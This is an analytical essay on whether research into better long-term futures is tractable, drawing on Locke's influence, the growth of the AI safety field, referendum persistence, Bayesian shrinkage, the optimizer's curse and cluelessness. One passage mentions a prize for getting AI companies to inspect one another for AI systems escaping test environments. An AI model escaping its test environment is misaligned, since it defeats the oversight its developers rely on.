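Locke's influence is equally hard to measure. In *America's Philosopher*, the historian Claire Rydell Arcenas argues that early Americans valued him mainly for his writing on knowledge and education. Colonists consulted him on raising children and reading the Bible, but relied more on Montesquieu and others for political principles. They did read his political works, as City Journal's *How We Read Locke* explains, but the modern focus on his *Second Treatise* owes more to twentieth-century concerns than to theirs. In a review for *Locke Studies*, Haines takes the book to mean that Locke was not the philosopher of the American Revolution.

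Azerrad (2023), in *Locked Out*, strongly disagrees. He calls Locke's influence on the founding "so overwhelming and obvious that only an academic could deny it", and notes that Thomas Jefferson borrowed two turns of phrase from him. The borrowing shows that Jefferson knew Locke's ideas, but not that the colonies would have stayed British or written a different constitution without them. Even if Azerrad is right, the influence was slow. Locke published the *Second Treatise* in 1689, 87 years before the Declaration of Independence, and researchers who want to affect decisions about advanced AI probably can't wait that long.

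The number of failures matters as much as the size of the successes. Many people have designed ideal constitutions or plans for world government that nobody adopted, and three successes could come from a hundred attempts or from a hundred thousand. From a baseline of 10%, success can raise the chance of a near-best future by at most 90 percentage points, so an effort with a 1% chance of success would add at most 0.9 points on average. To add 3 points on average, an effort would need at least a 3.3% chance of success, or a 10% chance if success added 30 points.

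Influential thinkers can also do harm. In *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, MacAskill warns that some utopian movements of the twentieth century were extraordinarily harmful. A record of small groups changing history has to include these movements, and they are evidence against the idea that influence alone makes a near-best future more likely.

### AI safety as a test case

Forethought's more recent example is the effort to prevent AI takeover. About ten years before Forethought's 2025 essays, people worried about the problem had almost nowhere to work or donate except the Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Forethought's researchers doubted that the field could achieve much. They now say they were wrong, because people can choose between dozens of good organisations. MacAskill concludes that concerted effort "made" the problem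 tractable, and he thinks it could do the same for better futures.

The number of people working full-time at AI safety organisations grew from about 400 in 2022 to about 1,100 in 2025. Of the 2025 total, about 600 were in technical research and 500 in areas such as policy and advocacy. These are rough estimates from lists of organisations. They leave out many researchers at universities and companies that don't describe themselves as AI safety groups, and they include some people who mostly work on other things. They probably also overstate the growth, because several of the larger policy groups in the 2025 count already existed in 2022, when the estimate for all non-technical work was only 100 people. A curve fitted to the number of technical staff since 2010 gives growth of 21% a year.

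Donations have risen too. The figures in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) add up to about $570 million for 2025 and about $1.85 billion expected for 2026. Many of them are guesses, some of the money is counted twice, and the largest item, $1 billion from Coefficient Giving, covers catastrophic risks in general, not just AI. The figures also include $250 million that Manifund expects from the OpenAI Foundation, which said in June that it was finalising AI grants but had not published a list of them by 1 November.

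Coefficient Giving's money comes mainly from two people, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. An earlier edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) noted that the other big funders had been in the field for a long time, and that AI's new prominence hadn't yet brought in much money from recent converts. AI safety may therefore have grown in large part because it attracted a few very rich supporters early, and other fields can't assume they will do the same.

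#### Who or what made the field grow

Forethought credits research that clarified which strategies were promising, new organisations that could absorb money and talent, and progress in machine learning. The people trying to build the field produced the research and the organisations, but machine learning, which gave safety researchers real systems to study, would have advanced without them.

The dates suggest that technology played a large part. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute was founded in 2000 and the Future of Humanity Institute in 2005, but the number of technical researchers grew slowly until about 2020. Of the 70 technical groups in the 2025 count, 54 started in 2021 or later, at least seven years after Bostrom's book came out. This is roughly what we would expect if people joined because AI had become impressive.

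It's also consistent with a more modest role for Bostrom and other early writers. When interest in AI grew rapidly, newcomers found arguments and a few organisations already in place. Without them, they might have worked on something else or taken years to reach the same ideas. Several of the groups in the count date from 2016, soon after the book. But we can't observe how the decade would have gone without *Superintelligence*, and other people were already making similar arguments when it appeared.

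#### Whether the risk fell

The AI safety field's effect on institutions is easier to show than its effect on risk. Britain and the United States set up government institutes for AI safety in 2023. Independent groups such as METR and Apollo Research evaluate AI models, and MATS, a research fellowship, reports that 80% of its pre-2025 alumni went on to work in AI safety. Early advocates would have found most of this hard to imagine, but some of it might have happened without the field's efforts because companies and voters were alarmed about AI.

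None of these facts measures the chance of a catastrophe. Forethought's evidence that the field is tractable is mostly about places to work and donate, which are resources going into the problem. Forethought also suggests that current AI safety work may still have its impact mainly through field-building. If so, most of the reduction in risk is still to come. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* points to past successes, but it's an appeal to new donors, so it is likely to leave out failures.

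A field can also grow while the problem it addresses gets worse. OpenAI had about 300 employees in 2021 and about 3,000 in 2025, and according to a rough estimate, work on making AI more capable grows 30–40% a year. If that work grows 35% a year while technical safety research grows 21%, the ratio of safety researchers to capabilities researchers would fall by about 10% a year and halve in a little over six years. People and money also tend to enter a field when the danger looks more serious, so growth may partly reflect an increase in risk.

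Some basic AI safety precautions were still missing in 2026. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker, announced a prize of $5–20 million for getting leading AI companies to start inspecting one another, under independent supervision, for problems such as AI systems escaping from test environments. The prize, which Manifund lists among the fund's open opportunities, would be unnecessary if researchers had already persuaded the companies to do this.

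The example of AI safety therefore supports one part of the claim about a 3-point shift, that a field can grow from a handful of people to around a thousand. It gives no estimate of how much each doubling achieves, which was the most important unknown in the headcount calculation. Forethought also chose the example knowing that the field had grown. A fairer test would be to list the fields that looked neglected and important in 2005 and count how many had a thousand people 20 years later.

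### How long political decisions last

If a research effort persuades governments to adopt a policy, its effect on the future also depends on whether the policy lasts. The best evidence on this comes from American referendums. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff traced what happened to more than 800 state policies that had gone to close votes since 1900. The paper's abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* (2023).

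He compared policies that barely passed with policies that barely failed, in votes within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold. A proposal that wins 50.4% of the vote is probably much like one that wins 49.6%, so any large difference in what happens to them later should come from the result itself. This method, which economists call a regression discontinuity design, deals with the usual problem that popular policies both pass more often and last longer.

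A hundred years after the vote, just under 80% of the policies that barely passed were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that barely failed. Passing a referendum raised the chance of having the policy a century later by about 40 percentage points. Many of the failed proposals became law in the first few years or decades, and after that the gap closed much more slowly. In *How Long Do Policy Changes Matter?*, a forum post about the paper, Freitas-Groff says that people who estimate the value of campaigns typically assume that winning one brings a policy forward by about five years. His results suggest that the true figure is more than ten times that.

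His preferred explanation is that people stop paying attention. A policy gets on the ballot when interest in it is unusually high, and once interest returns to normal, few politicians try to repeal it if it passed or revive it if it failed. He found no evidence that voters come to like a policy because it passed. Policies with large effects on state budgets lasted about as long as the rest, so trivial laws that nobody bothers to repeal don't fully explain the pattern.

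*The aftermath of ballot box success and failure* (Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz, 2023) shows a similar pattern in land conservation over a shorter period. It compares towns where a conservation referendum barely failed with towns where one barely passed. The towns that voted no later held about 0.5 more referendums each and passed about 0.28 more, so some defeats were temporary but many were not.

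These results bear on the treaty clause about travel beyond the solar system, which had an assumed 0.3 chance of lasting. Freitas-Groff's 40 points already allow for the possibility that someone else gets the policy adopted later, which the original calculation left out. With 0.4 in place of 0.3, the shift is

0.5 × 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.002

or 0.2 percentage points instead of 0.15. If nobody else would ever push for the clause, the appropriate figure is probably higher. Freitas-Groff puts the effect of a successful campaign at about 60 points when its supporters would otherwise never try, though he describes the assumption behind this as fairly strong. That would make the shift 0.3 points.

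A clause about distant stars may not last as long as an ordinary state law. In his data, policies that attracted more interest after the vote lasted less well, and policies open to bargaining, such as taxes, often passed later in a weaker form if they failed at first. The clause is obscure now, but once a country could send spacecraft to those stars, it would become one of the most important laws in existence, and people would no longer overlook it as they do an ordinary state law.

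#### From a century to a thousand years

Nobody can tell from these referendums what happens over millennia. If the effect shrank to 40% of its previous size every century, after a thousand years it would be

0.4¹⁰ ≈ 0.0001

or about 0.01 percentage points. The effect fades more slowly after the early decades, however. If it faded by only 0.1% a year from the hundredth year onwards, 16 points would remain after a thousand years but only about 0.002 after ten thousand. The data can't show which rate is right, because only votes held by the early 1920s have a hundred years of history behind them, and all of those took place in a country that kept the same constitution throughout. Freitas-Groff also points out that technology may make a policy irrelevant before politics removes it. He gives the example of a law against an existential risk that people have since solved in another way.

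Some economists claim to have found effects that lasted for many centuries. Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth, for example, reported in 2012 that German towns where people attacked Jews during the Black Death were also more antisemitic in the 1920s and 1930s. Such studies compare places, and neighbouring places resemble one another for many reasons, including climate, soil and trade. A hundred towns in two regions may then provide little more information than the two regions alone, and an ordinary statistical test that treats them as a hundred separate cases will greatly overstate the certainty of the result.

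In *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019), the economist Morgan Kelly examined 27 such studies from leading journals. He replaced their historical explanations with random numbers that varied smoothly across the map, and these often explained the modern outcomes better. Many of the published tests therefore can't distinguish an effect of the distant past from a coincidence of geography, though such effects may still exist. Freitas-Groff's results are less exposed to this problem because he compared the outcomes of close votes, not regions with different histories.

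Even if all the longer studies were right, they would be poor evidence that anyone can steer the future, because an action can have lasting consequences without anyone being able to choose them in advance. The mobs of the fourteenth century, for example, weren't trying to affect the twentieth.

### Whether anyone has steered a civilisation

In a March 2025 forum post, *but is increasing the value of futures tractable?* (Davidmanheim, 2025), David Manheim used this lack of evidence as part of a broader argument that work on better futures is much less tractable than preventing extinction. He argued that researchers know the most plausible causes of extinction and have some idea how to avoid at least causing it themselves. But a future in which humanity survives could develop in an enormous number of ways, and nobody has a strong precedent for guiding a complex society over thousands of years.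 Bentham's Bulldog considers a similar worry in his post, where he says that cavemen who tried to improve the far future would have been wasting their time.

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, questioned whether extinction is so different. He quoted a paper Manheim had cited, which says human extinction would require events that have been historically very unlikely or entirely unprecedented. Manheim replied that this description mainly fits dangers people create themselves, which matter most and are the paper's main subject. But that leaves both preventing extinction and improving the long-term future without a track record. Manheim's argument is better understood as a claim that researchers can say how a pandemic would kill people and what would stop it, but can say much less about what would make civilisation flourish in a million years.

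Another commenter, Nick Laing, agreed with Manheim but pointed to campaigns that had deliberately improved the future, including those for the abolition of slavery, women's suffrage, civil rights, nuclear treaties, a ban on poison gas and free HIV treatment. Nearly all worked by winning a specific change in law or custom, and Laing struggled to see how anything less concrete would succeed. He added that a popular reform can become very hard to reverse, citing Obamacare, the American health insurance law.

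Manheim accepted most of this but thought Laing gave too much credit to protest and too little to changes in elite opinion, since some of the reforms happened without any mass movement. Laing replied that campaigners had probably forced reluctant elites to act on HIV treatment, civil rights and women's suffrage.

This disagreement matters especially for a research effort. If persuading a few hundred influential people is enough, a small group of researchers could do it. But if lasting reform usually takes a mass movement, even a thousand researchers would need to find millions of supporters for causes such as rights for digital minds, and would have to spend most of their effort on campaigning. Laing's examples also suggest that the Forethought proposals with the best precedents are those that would have governments do something definite now, such as adopt a rule against AI-assisted coups,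 rather than plans to keep people's moral views open to revision over the next million years.

#### If AI makes institutions durable

Other commenters on Manheim's post replied, much as MacAskill does in his case for lock-in, that AI will remove the reasons past efforts faded. Tyler John argued that whoever chose the goals of sufficiently powerful and stable AI agents could predict, at least roughly, what would happen to the universe. Derek Shiller argued more broadly that technology helps people design institutions that keep to their founders' aims.

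Manheim answered that giving powerful AI systems the right goals is the problem of AI alignment, which most people would count as work on survival. He thought that without much more progress, powerful agents with simple goals would almost guarantee a terrible outcome, probably including human extinction. John suggested building superintelligence from digital copies of human brains, or from systems whose behaviour people could formally verify, but neither John nor Manheim showed that this would be practical in time.

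Shiller's version doesn't depend on a single all-powerful agent, and it weakens Manheim's objection, because past failure to control events over thousands of years is little evidence about institutions of a kind that has never existed. But it weakens the favourable precedents for the same reason. Someone who thinks AI will make past institutions a poor guide can't also cite the survival of American state laws as evidence that a space treaty will last for a billion years. History can still help with the earlier steps, such as estimating how often governments take up outsiders' proposals. The claim that the result would be permanent then rests on the theory of lock-in.

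### Whether a new field has time

The time it takes to start new efforts may matter more than the fading of old ones. AI safety took far longer to mature than the three years Forethought would like to have before AGI. The field's rapid growth began 20 years after the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was founded.

Researchers on better futures could move faster than AI safety researchers did because they can use institutions that AI safety had to create. Lightcone Commons, a grantmaking platform launched in July 2026, aims to run a funding round every month. But most of the new money is for preventing catastrophes. Coefficient Giving has invited people to found new organisations and could give the largest more than $200 million, but it automatically rejects proposals unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI. Forethought had already warned that Coefficient Giving would not want to fund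 many of the areas Forethought recommends. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit that expects to give up to $100 million in 2026, does support work on the welfare of AI systems.

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive differ by almost two decades. In July 2026, Metaculus's list of AGI questions gave October 2032 as the date for the first general AI system. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reported median dates of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, assuming AGI arrives before 2100. Some of the difference comes from definitions. The institute's definition requires AGI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

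The table shows how large a field of ten people would become by different dates at two growth rates. The lower rate is the long-run growth rate of technical AI safety research. The higher rate comes from estimates of 400 people in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025, and is probably too fast.

| AGI arrives in | Field size at 21% growth a year | Field size at 40% growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 18 | 27 |
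| 6 years (about 2032) | 31 | 75 |
| 24 years (about 2050) | 970 | 32,000 |

If each doubling closes 1% of the gap between the current probability of a near-best future and certainty, raising that probability by 3 percentage points takes about a hundred people. At either growth rate, the field would still be smaller than that in 2032 but would pass it long before 2050. A large donor could speed up growth, but new researchers need time to learn the subject, and those who join in the last year before an important decision will have little time to influence it.

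Forethought also advises many people to build up skills or savings first and contribute once there are more opportunities. That is sensible if AGI is 20 years away, but if it arrives in 2032, someone who starts a four-year doctorate now will have about two years to use it. Savings could keep more of their value, because a donor could wait and spend them on AI labour once it can do useful research.

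## Correcting estimates for error, selection and unknown side effects

A raw estimate of the shift, whether it comes from a headcount, a chain of steps or a survey, includes no correction for errors in its inputs. If the estimate is both rough and unusually large, it is probably too high, especially if someone picked it out of many because of its size. It may also have the wrong sign, since research meant to improve the long-term future could make it worse.

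### How far to trust a rough estimate

Suppose someone believes, before seeing any calculation, that research programmes of a certain size change the probability of a near-best future by zero on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. Statisticians call this belief a prior. A model then gives an estimate of 3 points, with a standard error of 2. If the prior and the error both follow bell curves, the best combination is an average that weights each number by the inverse of its variance:

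adjusted estimate = (m / τ² + x / σ²) / (1 / τ² + 1 / σ²)

Here m and τ are the mean and standard deviation of the prior, x is the new estimate and σ is its standard error. In this case the adjusted estimate is

(0 / 0.25 + 3 / 4) / (1 / 0.25 + 1 / 4) = 0.75 / 4.25 ≈ 0.18

percentage points. A better model with a standard error of 1 would leave 0.6. Statisticians call this adjustment shrinkage.

Holden Karnofsky made the best-known case for correcting rough estimates for error in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), published by GiveWell, the charity evaluator he co-founded. It criticises donors who multiply several rough guesses and act on the product because they think it is as likely to be too low as too high. Karnofsky compares a restaurant that has three reviews averaging 5 stars with one that has 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most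 people would trust the second more. The website BeerAdvocate treats every beer as if it had ten extra reviews at the site's average of 3.66. Under that rule, the first restaurant would score 3.97 and the second 4.70.

Karnofsky's most striking result concerns claims whose error is as large as the claim itself. If the prior has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, a claim of X with a standard error of X shrinks to

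X / (X² + 1)

so beyond a certain size, a bolder claim deserves a lower adjusted estimate. With the 0.5-point prior, a claim of 3 points that could easily be 0 or 6 shrinks to 0.08 points. A claim of 30 points that could easily be 0 or 60 shrinks to 0.008. Karnofsky therefore distrusts rule-of-thumb discounts. Someone who cuts both claims by 90% to be safe would still expect 0.3 points from the first and 3 from the second.

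He gives more weight to conclusions supported by several unrelated lines of analysis. Four independent estimates of 3 points, each with a standard error of 2, have a combined standard error of 1, and the adjusted estimate is 0.6 points. But estimates of a near-best future's probability tend to share a baseline and many guesses. If each pair of errors had a correlation of 0.75, the combined standard error would be about 1.8 and the adjusted estimate would be 0.21 points.

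The result depends at least as much on the prior as on the model's quality. The table shows what remains of a 3-point estimate under different priors, all centred on zero.

| Standard deviation of the prior, in points | Adjusted estimate if the standard error is 2 | Adjusted estimate if the standard error is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.007 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.4 |

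Nobody has a principled way to choose between these rows. Karnofsky acknowledges that it is unclear which group of past projects should supply the prior even for ordinary charities, and he declines to put a number on his own prior. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, worked out the formula for GiveWell. He said in the comments that he meant it to show that raw estimates mislead, and that using it for a precise calculation would be much harder.

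It's also unclear whether a reader should shrink the few percentage points that Bentham's Bulldog suggested. The formula suits an estimate that leaves out prior expectations, such as one made by multiplying guesses together. An overall judgement may already include those expectations, and shrinking it would then count the same scepticism twice.

### Priors with heavy tails

A bell-shaped prior with a standard deviation of 0.5 assigns about a one-in-a-billion chance to a true shift of 3 points or more. That seems far too confident for a field that has barely started.

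The philosopher Toby Ord objected to Karnofsky's choice of prior in the comments. He agreed that people should adjust their estimates but said that in some cases the right prior is neither normal (a bell curve) nor log-normal (a bell curve in orders of magnitude). Karnofsky replied that those shapes were more reasonable for existential risk than Ord thought and that most of his argument didn't depend on them.

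The shape of the prior can matter a lot. Suppose someone is 95% confident in the 0.5-point prior but sees a 5% chance that research is far more powerful, with effects that have a standard deviation of 5 points. The combined prior has a much heavier tail than the original bell curve.

| Standard error of a 3-point estimate | Adjusted estimate, bell-shaped prior | Adjusted estimate, mixture |
|---|---|---|
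| 2 | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.9 |

If the standard error is 0.5, error is so unlikely to have produced the 3-point estimate that the person should become 98% confident that research is powerful. If it is 2, error could easily have produced the estimate, and their confidence stays at about 5%. A heavy tail therefore limits how much an estimate is corrected down when the estimate is large compared with its standard error, but the raw estimates for better futures are not large compared with theirs.

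*Horseshoe-Type Shrinkage from Ratio-Generated Priors* (2026), a statistics paper, proves that under certain heavy-tailed priors, the amount to subtract from an estimate approaches zero as the estimate grows. If the prior's density falls with the square of the distance from zero, the subtraction is roughly 2σ²/x for a large estimate x with standard error σ. An estimate of 30 points with a standard error of 2 would lose only about 0.27 points, whereas the bell-shaped prior removes 94% of any estimate with that standard error.

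Shrinking estimates with a normal prior can make them less accurate if the true effects have heavy enough tails, as happened in simulations for *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026). Businesses with many past experiments can avoid this mistake by fitting the prior to their data. *Empirical Bayes for Large-scale Randomized Experiments* (2020) does so with Amazon's experiments, and the fitted prior has heavier tails and shrinks estimates less than a mixture of three normal distributions. Work on better futures has no comparable record to fit a prior to.

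Errors in estimates of the long-term future are unlikely to be bell-shaped. Doubling all four inputs to the treaty calculation, for example, multiplied its result by 16. This weakens an argument by one commenter on *How much do you believe your results* that shrinkage hardly matters if the best projects are ten standard deviations better than average, because a bell-shaped error is tiny by comparison. *Too Much Good News is Bad News* (2024) explains that when several heavy-tailed influences add up to an extreme total, one of them usually accounts for most of it. An estimate is the sum of the truth and an error, so if both have heavy tails, an enormous estimate probably reflects either an enormous effect or one enormous mistake in the calculation. The mistake seems more likely when the estimate is a product of guesses about the next billion years.

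When errors multiply, it may make sense to work in orders of magnitude. Suppose a person's prior is centred on 0.03 points, a model gives 3 points, and each figure has a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. The median of the adjusted estimate is then 0.3 points, halfway between the two on a logarithmic scale. The average is about 1.1 points, because the true shift could be much larger. This adjustment is much smaller than the one from 3 to 0.18, but it assumes that research can't do harm, since a negative number has no logarithm. Ord raised the same difficulty about health programmes, some of which do more harm than good.

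### Choosing the cause that looks best

Even if each estimate is right on average, the highest of several will usually be too high. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse and showed it with simple examples in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). Suppose someone estimates the value of three equally good options, each with an independent, bell-shaped error. The highest estimate will exceed the true value by 0.85 standard deviations on average. With ten options the excess is 1.54 standard deviations, and with 30 it is about 2, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

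Imagine that ten research projects would each raise the probability of a near-best future by 0.1 percentage points, and that estimates of their effects have a standard error of 0.5. The project that looks best will have an average estimate of

0.1 + 1.54 × 0.5 = 0.87

points, almost nine times its real effect. A donor who funds it will be disappointed, though nobody has made a biased estimate.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that the curse doesn't depend on normal distributions. The option with the highest estimate is chosen, so its estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best option. The best option's estimate is right on average, and its true value is at least as high as the chosen option's. So the chosen option's estimate is, on average, at least as high as its true value.

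The optimizer's curse is weaker when the options differ more in true value, because the best option is then more likely to have the highest estimate. For three options whose true values are one standard error apart, Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected the expected disappointment from their published 0.22 standard errors to 0.54. With gaps of three standard errors, it is only 0.07. The best reply to someone who uses the curse to dismiss a high estimate is therefore that the leading cause might be much better than the rest, but knowing this would require fairly precise estimates.

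Shared errors also weaken the optimizer's curse. Smith and Winkler give the example of several plans for the same oil field, which all depend on one guess about how much oil is there. Most of Forethought's estimates for its proposals also depend on a shared guess, about lock-in. If that guess is too high, they all look too good, and picking the best one adds little further error. Comparisons between causes are different, because the value of malaria nets, for example, doesn't depend on lock-in in the same way. Work on better futures is more likely to rank first in such a comparison if people have overestimated the chance of lock-in.

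The curse can inflate estimates enormously when errors run to orders of magnitude. If ten equally good causes have estimates with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, the highest estimate is typically too high by a factor of about 35 (10 to the power of 1.54). With a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude, the factor is about 40,000. The blogger titotal (2026) applied the curse to existential risk in *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, but warned that the analysis wasn't rigorous. No one has done the same for better futures, but its advocates also chose that cause partly for its very high estimated value, and their uncertainty about its tractability alone covers a factor of ten.

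Estimates can also be too high because of who chooses to make them. If 30 equally informed writers guessed how much good a new field could do, the most optimistic would be the most likely to join it and write about it. Bentham's Bulldog works at Forethought, so this writer's estimate may be at the upper end of what thoughtful people would say.

#### Correcting for selection

Smith and Winkler recommend shrinking every estimate towards a prior before ranking the options. If the prior is right, the adjusted value of the top-ranked option needs no further discount, however many options were compared. An estimate already shrunk from 3 points to 0.18 shouldn't be cut again just because better futures looked like the best cause on a list.

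The options themselves can sometimes supply the prior. *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler and a similar paper a year later both used hierarchical models, which do this. Suppose ten estimates have a standard deviation of 0.6 points, of which error accounts for 0.5. The true effects then have a variance of about

0.6² − 0.5² = 0.11

which is 31% of the total, so a project that looks 1 point better than average is probably about 0.3 points better. Bentham's Bulldog estimated none of the eleven proposals separately, so nobody can yet apply this method to them.

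Ben-Haim questions where the probabilities needed for a formal correction would come from, and suggests choosing the option that would still be good enough under the largest error in its estimate. Suppose project A is estimated at 3 points with a typical error of 2, and project B at 1 point with a typical error of 0.5. If a donor needs at least 0.1 points, A's estimate can be wrong by 1.45 times its typical error and B's by 1.8 times, so B is safer. If the donor needs 2 points, only A's estimate is high enough. A commenter on *The best cause will disappoint you* instead suggested comparing causes from several separate perspectives, so that no single calculation could decide the result. Both methods tend to favour modest projects with good evidence over projects with large estimates and little evidence.

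### When research could do harm

If research has a 60% chance of adding 3 percentage points and a 40% chance of removing 3, the expected shift is

0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 3 = 0.6

points. If the harmful outcome would remove 5 points instead, the expected shift is −0.2, even though the research is more likely to help than to harm. A bell-shaped prior centred on zero already allows for this possibility. After the adjustment from 3 points to 0.18, there is still about a 36% chance that the true effect is negative.

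This calculation requires an estimate of the chance of harm. In *Cluelessness* (2016), the philosopher Hilary Greaves examines whether people have any idea whether their actions make the world better overall. She begins with trivial actions, such as helping an old woman across the road. This delays other people by a few seconds, which changes who meets whom and which children they conceive, and those children affect everyone who comes after them. These effects don't fade, and they don't cancel out in practice, because the sum of many random steps tends to move further from zero.

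Greaves thinks such effects don't prevent us from choosing well. For every story in which helping the woman leads to a future dictator, there is an equally plausible story in which refusing to help does. These possibilities cancel out in expected value, so helping her has the higher expected value because of its known benefit. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness.

Complex cluelessness is harder to deal with than simple cluelessness. It arises when we have specific reasons to think one action will have much better long-run effects than another, specific reasons to think the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is malaria nets. Saving children's lives affects population size and may affect birth rates, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. These arguments aren't symmetric, so we can't assume they cancel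 out. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that the problem is worse than Greaves believes.

Several proposals for better futures look like complex cases. An expiry date in a space treaty might let a wiser generation correct the treaty's mistakes, or it might reopen the question just when one country has become strong enough to take everything. Rights for AI systems could prevent suffering on a vast scale or give power to systems with bad aims. Estimating the chance that such a measure helps requires weighing very different kinds of argument, so one careful person might say 60% and another could easily say 45%.

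According to Friederich's *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, Greaves suggests focusing on work that aims at the long term from the start. The long-run effects of malaria nets are unintended, whereas research on space law is meant to affect the long run. Choosing such work helps if the intended effect is larger than the side effects, but researchers could still be wrong about whether the intended effect is good.

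### Probabilities as ranges

Greaves explores the idea that in complex cases a person should use a set of probabilities instead of a single one. Suppose the evidence supports any probability from 40% to 70% that research adds 3 points, and that it otherwise subtracts 3 points. The expected shift is then anywhere from −0.6 to 1.2 points. If the expected shift from a larger programme ranges from −2 to 3 points, the programme is beneficial in expectation under some reasonable probabilities and harmful under others.

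It's tempting to take the midpoint, 0.5, and go ahead. But that treats the probabilities in the set as equally likely, which is a precise judgement of the kind the person has just said they can't make. Greaves compares three rules for what to do instead:

- A liberal rule permits any action unless some alternative is better according to every probability in the set. Both funding the programme and leaving it alone are then permissible.
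- A restrictive rule permits an action only if no alternative is better according to any probability in the set. Neither choice is then permissible.
- Under a supervaluational rule, it is indeterminate whether either choice is permissible.

She thinks the supervaluational rule best explains why such decisions feel so uncomfortable, because the person wants to act on facts about what is permissible, but those facts are unsettled. None of the rules recommends the programme.

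A wide range of estimates can still support a decision. A programme with a range of 0.1 to 5 points is worth doing if it costs nothing, although the size of its effect is very uncertain. Two options can also be compared when it is unclear whether either one helps or harms. If one version of the programme always adds 0.2 points more than another, whatever the probabilities, it is the better version even though both ranges include zero.

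Combining projects can remove uncertainty about whether they help or harm. Suppose project A adds 3 points if a certain theory of politics is true and removes 2 if it is false, and project B does the reverse. Someone with no idea whether the theory is true would put the expected shift from each project anywhere between −2 and 3 points, and could reasonably reject both. Together, though, they add exactly 1 point whether or not the theory is true. The philosopher Adam Elga used a similar pair of bets to argue that rational people need precise probabilities. Defenders of ranges can reply that someone who sees both projects at once should fund the pair, because funding both beats funding neither, whatever the probability that the theory is true. Real projects rarely offset each other this exactly.

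### Possibilities nobody has thought of

Anthony DiGiovanni (2026), a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes the argument further in a post also called *Cluelessness*. DiGiovanni argues that people are unaware of many possible consequences of their actions and understand the rest too vaguely to evaluate them. For instance, the phrase "AI takeover" covers an immense number of futures that may differ greatly in value.

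His argument has three premises. First, to prefer one action to another for the sake of everyone's good, a person needs some reason to expect that an ideal version of themselves who could consider every consequence would assign the preferred action a higher expected value. Second, people have no such reason in either direction if their understanding of the consequences is too coarse. Third, their understanding is currently that coarse for any two actions. He concludes that concern for the good of everyone, everywhere and at all times, gives nobody a reason to prefer any action to any other. People can still act on other values, such as honesty and compassion.

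DiGiovanni gives a practical test in an earlier post, *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (2025). He evaluates each strategy under every plausible way of filling in the missing details. If neither of two strategies is better under all of them, he declines to rank the strategies.

He supports the premise about coarse understanding by noting that people who try to do the most good keep discovering considerations that could reverse their conclusions. For example, Trammell points out that preventing a war may preserve a violent society. If a few decades of thinking have turned up several such considerations, more probably remain.

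DiGiovanni argues that not knowing whether unknown benefits or unknown harms are larger doesn't show that they cancel out, because each new discovery should change what people expect from the possibilities they haven't yet discovered. A commenter, Robi Rahman, replied that people should then simply update in the direction of the discoveries. DiGiovanni responded that the discoveries point in various directions, and that the right overall update is ambiguous.

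Another commenter, Elias Schmied, doubted that the hidden dangers of promoting wisdom, cooperation and altruism could outweigh the obvious benefits. One suggested danger is a commitment race, in which rivals rush to bind themselves to demands before others do. The disagreement matters for better futures because several of Forethought's proposals aim to make people wiser or more cooperative. Schmied's view is natural, but it depends on judging how likely and how bad a commitment race would be, which DiGiovanni says nobody can do.

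### Acting on a best guess

The most common reply is that people have to choose something, so they should use their best guess at the probabilities. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that delaying and gathering information are also choices, and bets of a kind. DiGiovanni agrees that people must choose, but says this doesn't give them a reason to think one choice is better for the world.

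Gregory Lewis, another critic he quotes, gives a more substantial defence. Lewis argues that people who make precise guesses about difficult political questions do better than chance, and that comparing long-run effects requires similar thinking. If intuition is even slightly more reliable than a coin toss, it is enough to break the tie. On that view, a careful estimate of 60% supports an expected shift of 0.6 points. But political forecasters have shown this skill only over short periods, and people thinking about the far future may be more likely to come up with hypotheses they find interesting than ones that matter.

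It's also hard to say when people should stop relying on a best guess. Greaves notes that choosing a degree, having children and going to war all involve strong arguments on both sides with no clear way to weigh them, yet people don't usually feel paralysed. She suggests that the paralysis some people feel about charity may be a mistake, or may have another cause. *The Train to Arbitraryland* similarly objects to DiGiovanni that no clear line separates decisions where people may trust a best guess from those where they must suspend judgement. DiGiovanni draws the line where a comparison depends on arbitrary choices about missing details. That seems a reasonable standard, but people who use it will disagree about which choices are arbitrary. Someone could apply it and still think that preventing a permanent dictatorship clearly does more good than harm, but be unable to say whether an expiry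 clause does.

### Keeping options open and finding out the sign

People who can't tell whether a measure would help may prefer to save their resources and avoid anything irreversible. Many of Forethought's proposals, such as postponing decisions about space, have this aim. The attraction is that a later generation would know more. Suppose a measure has a 60% chance of adding 3 points and a 40% chance of removing 3, and people can learn which is true before they decide. They would adopt it only if it helps, so the expected gain is

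0.6 × 3 = 1.8

points instead of 0.6. If the chance that it helps is anywhere from 40% to 70%, the gain is between 1.2 and 2.1 points, and the question of sign disappears.

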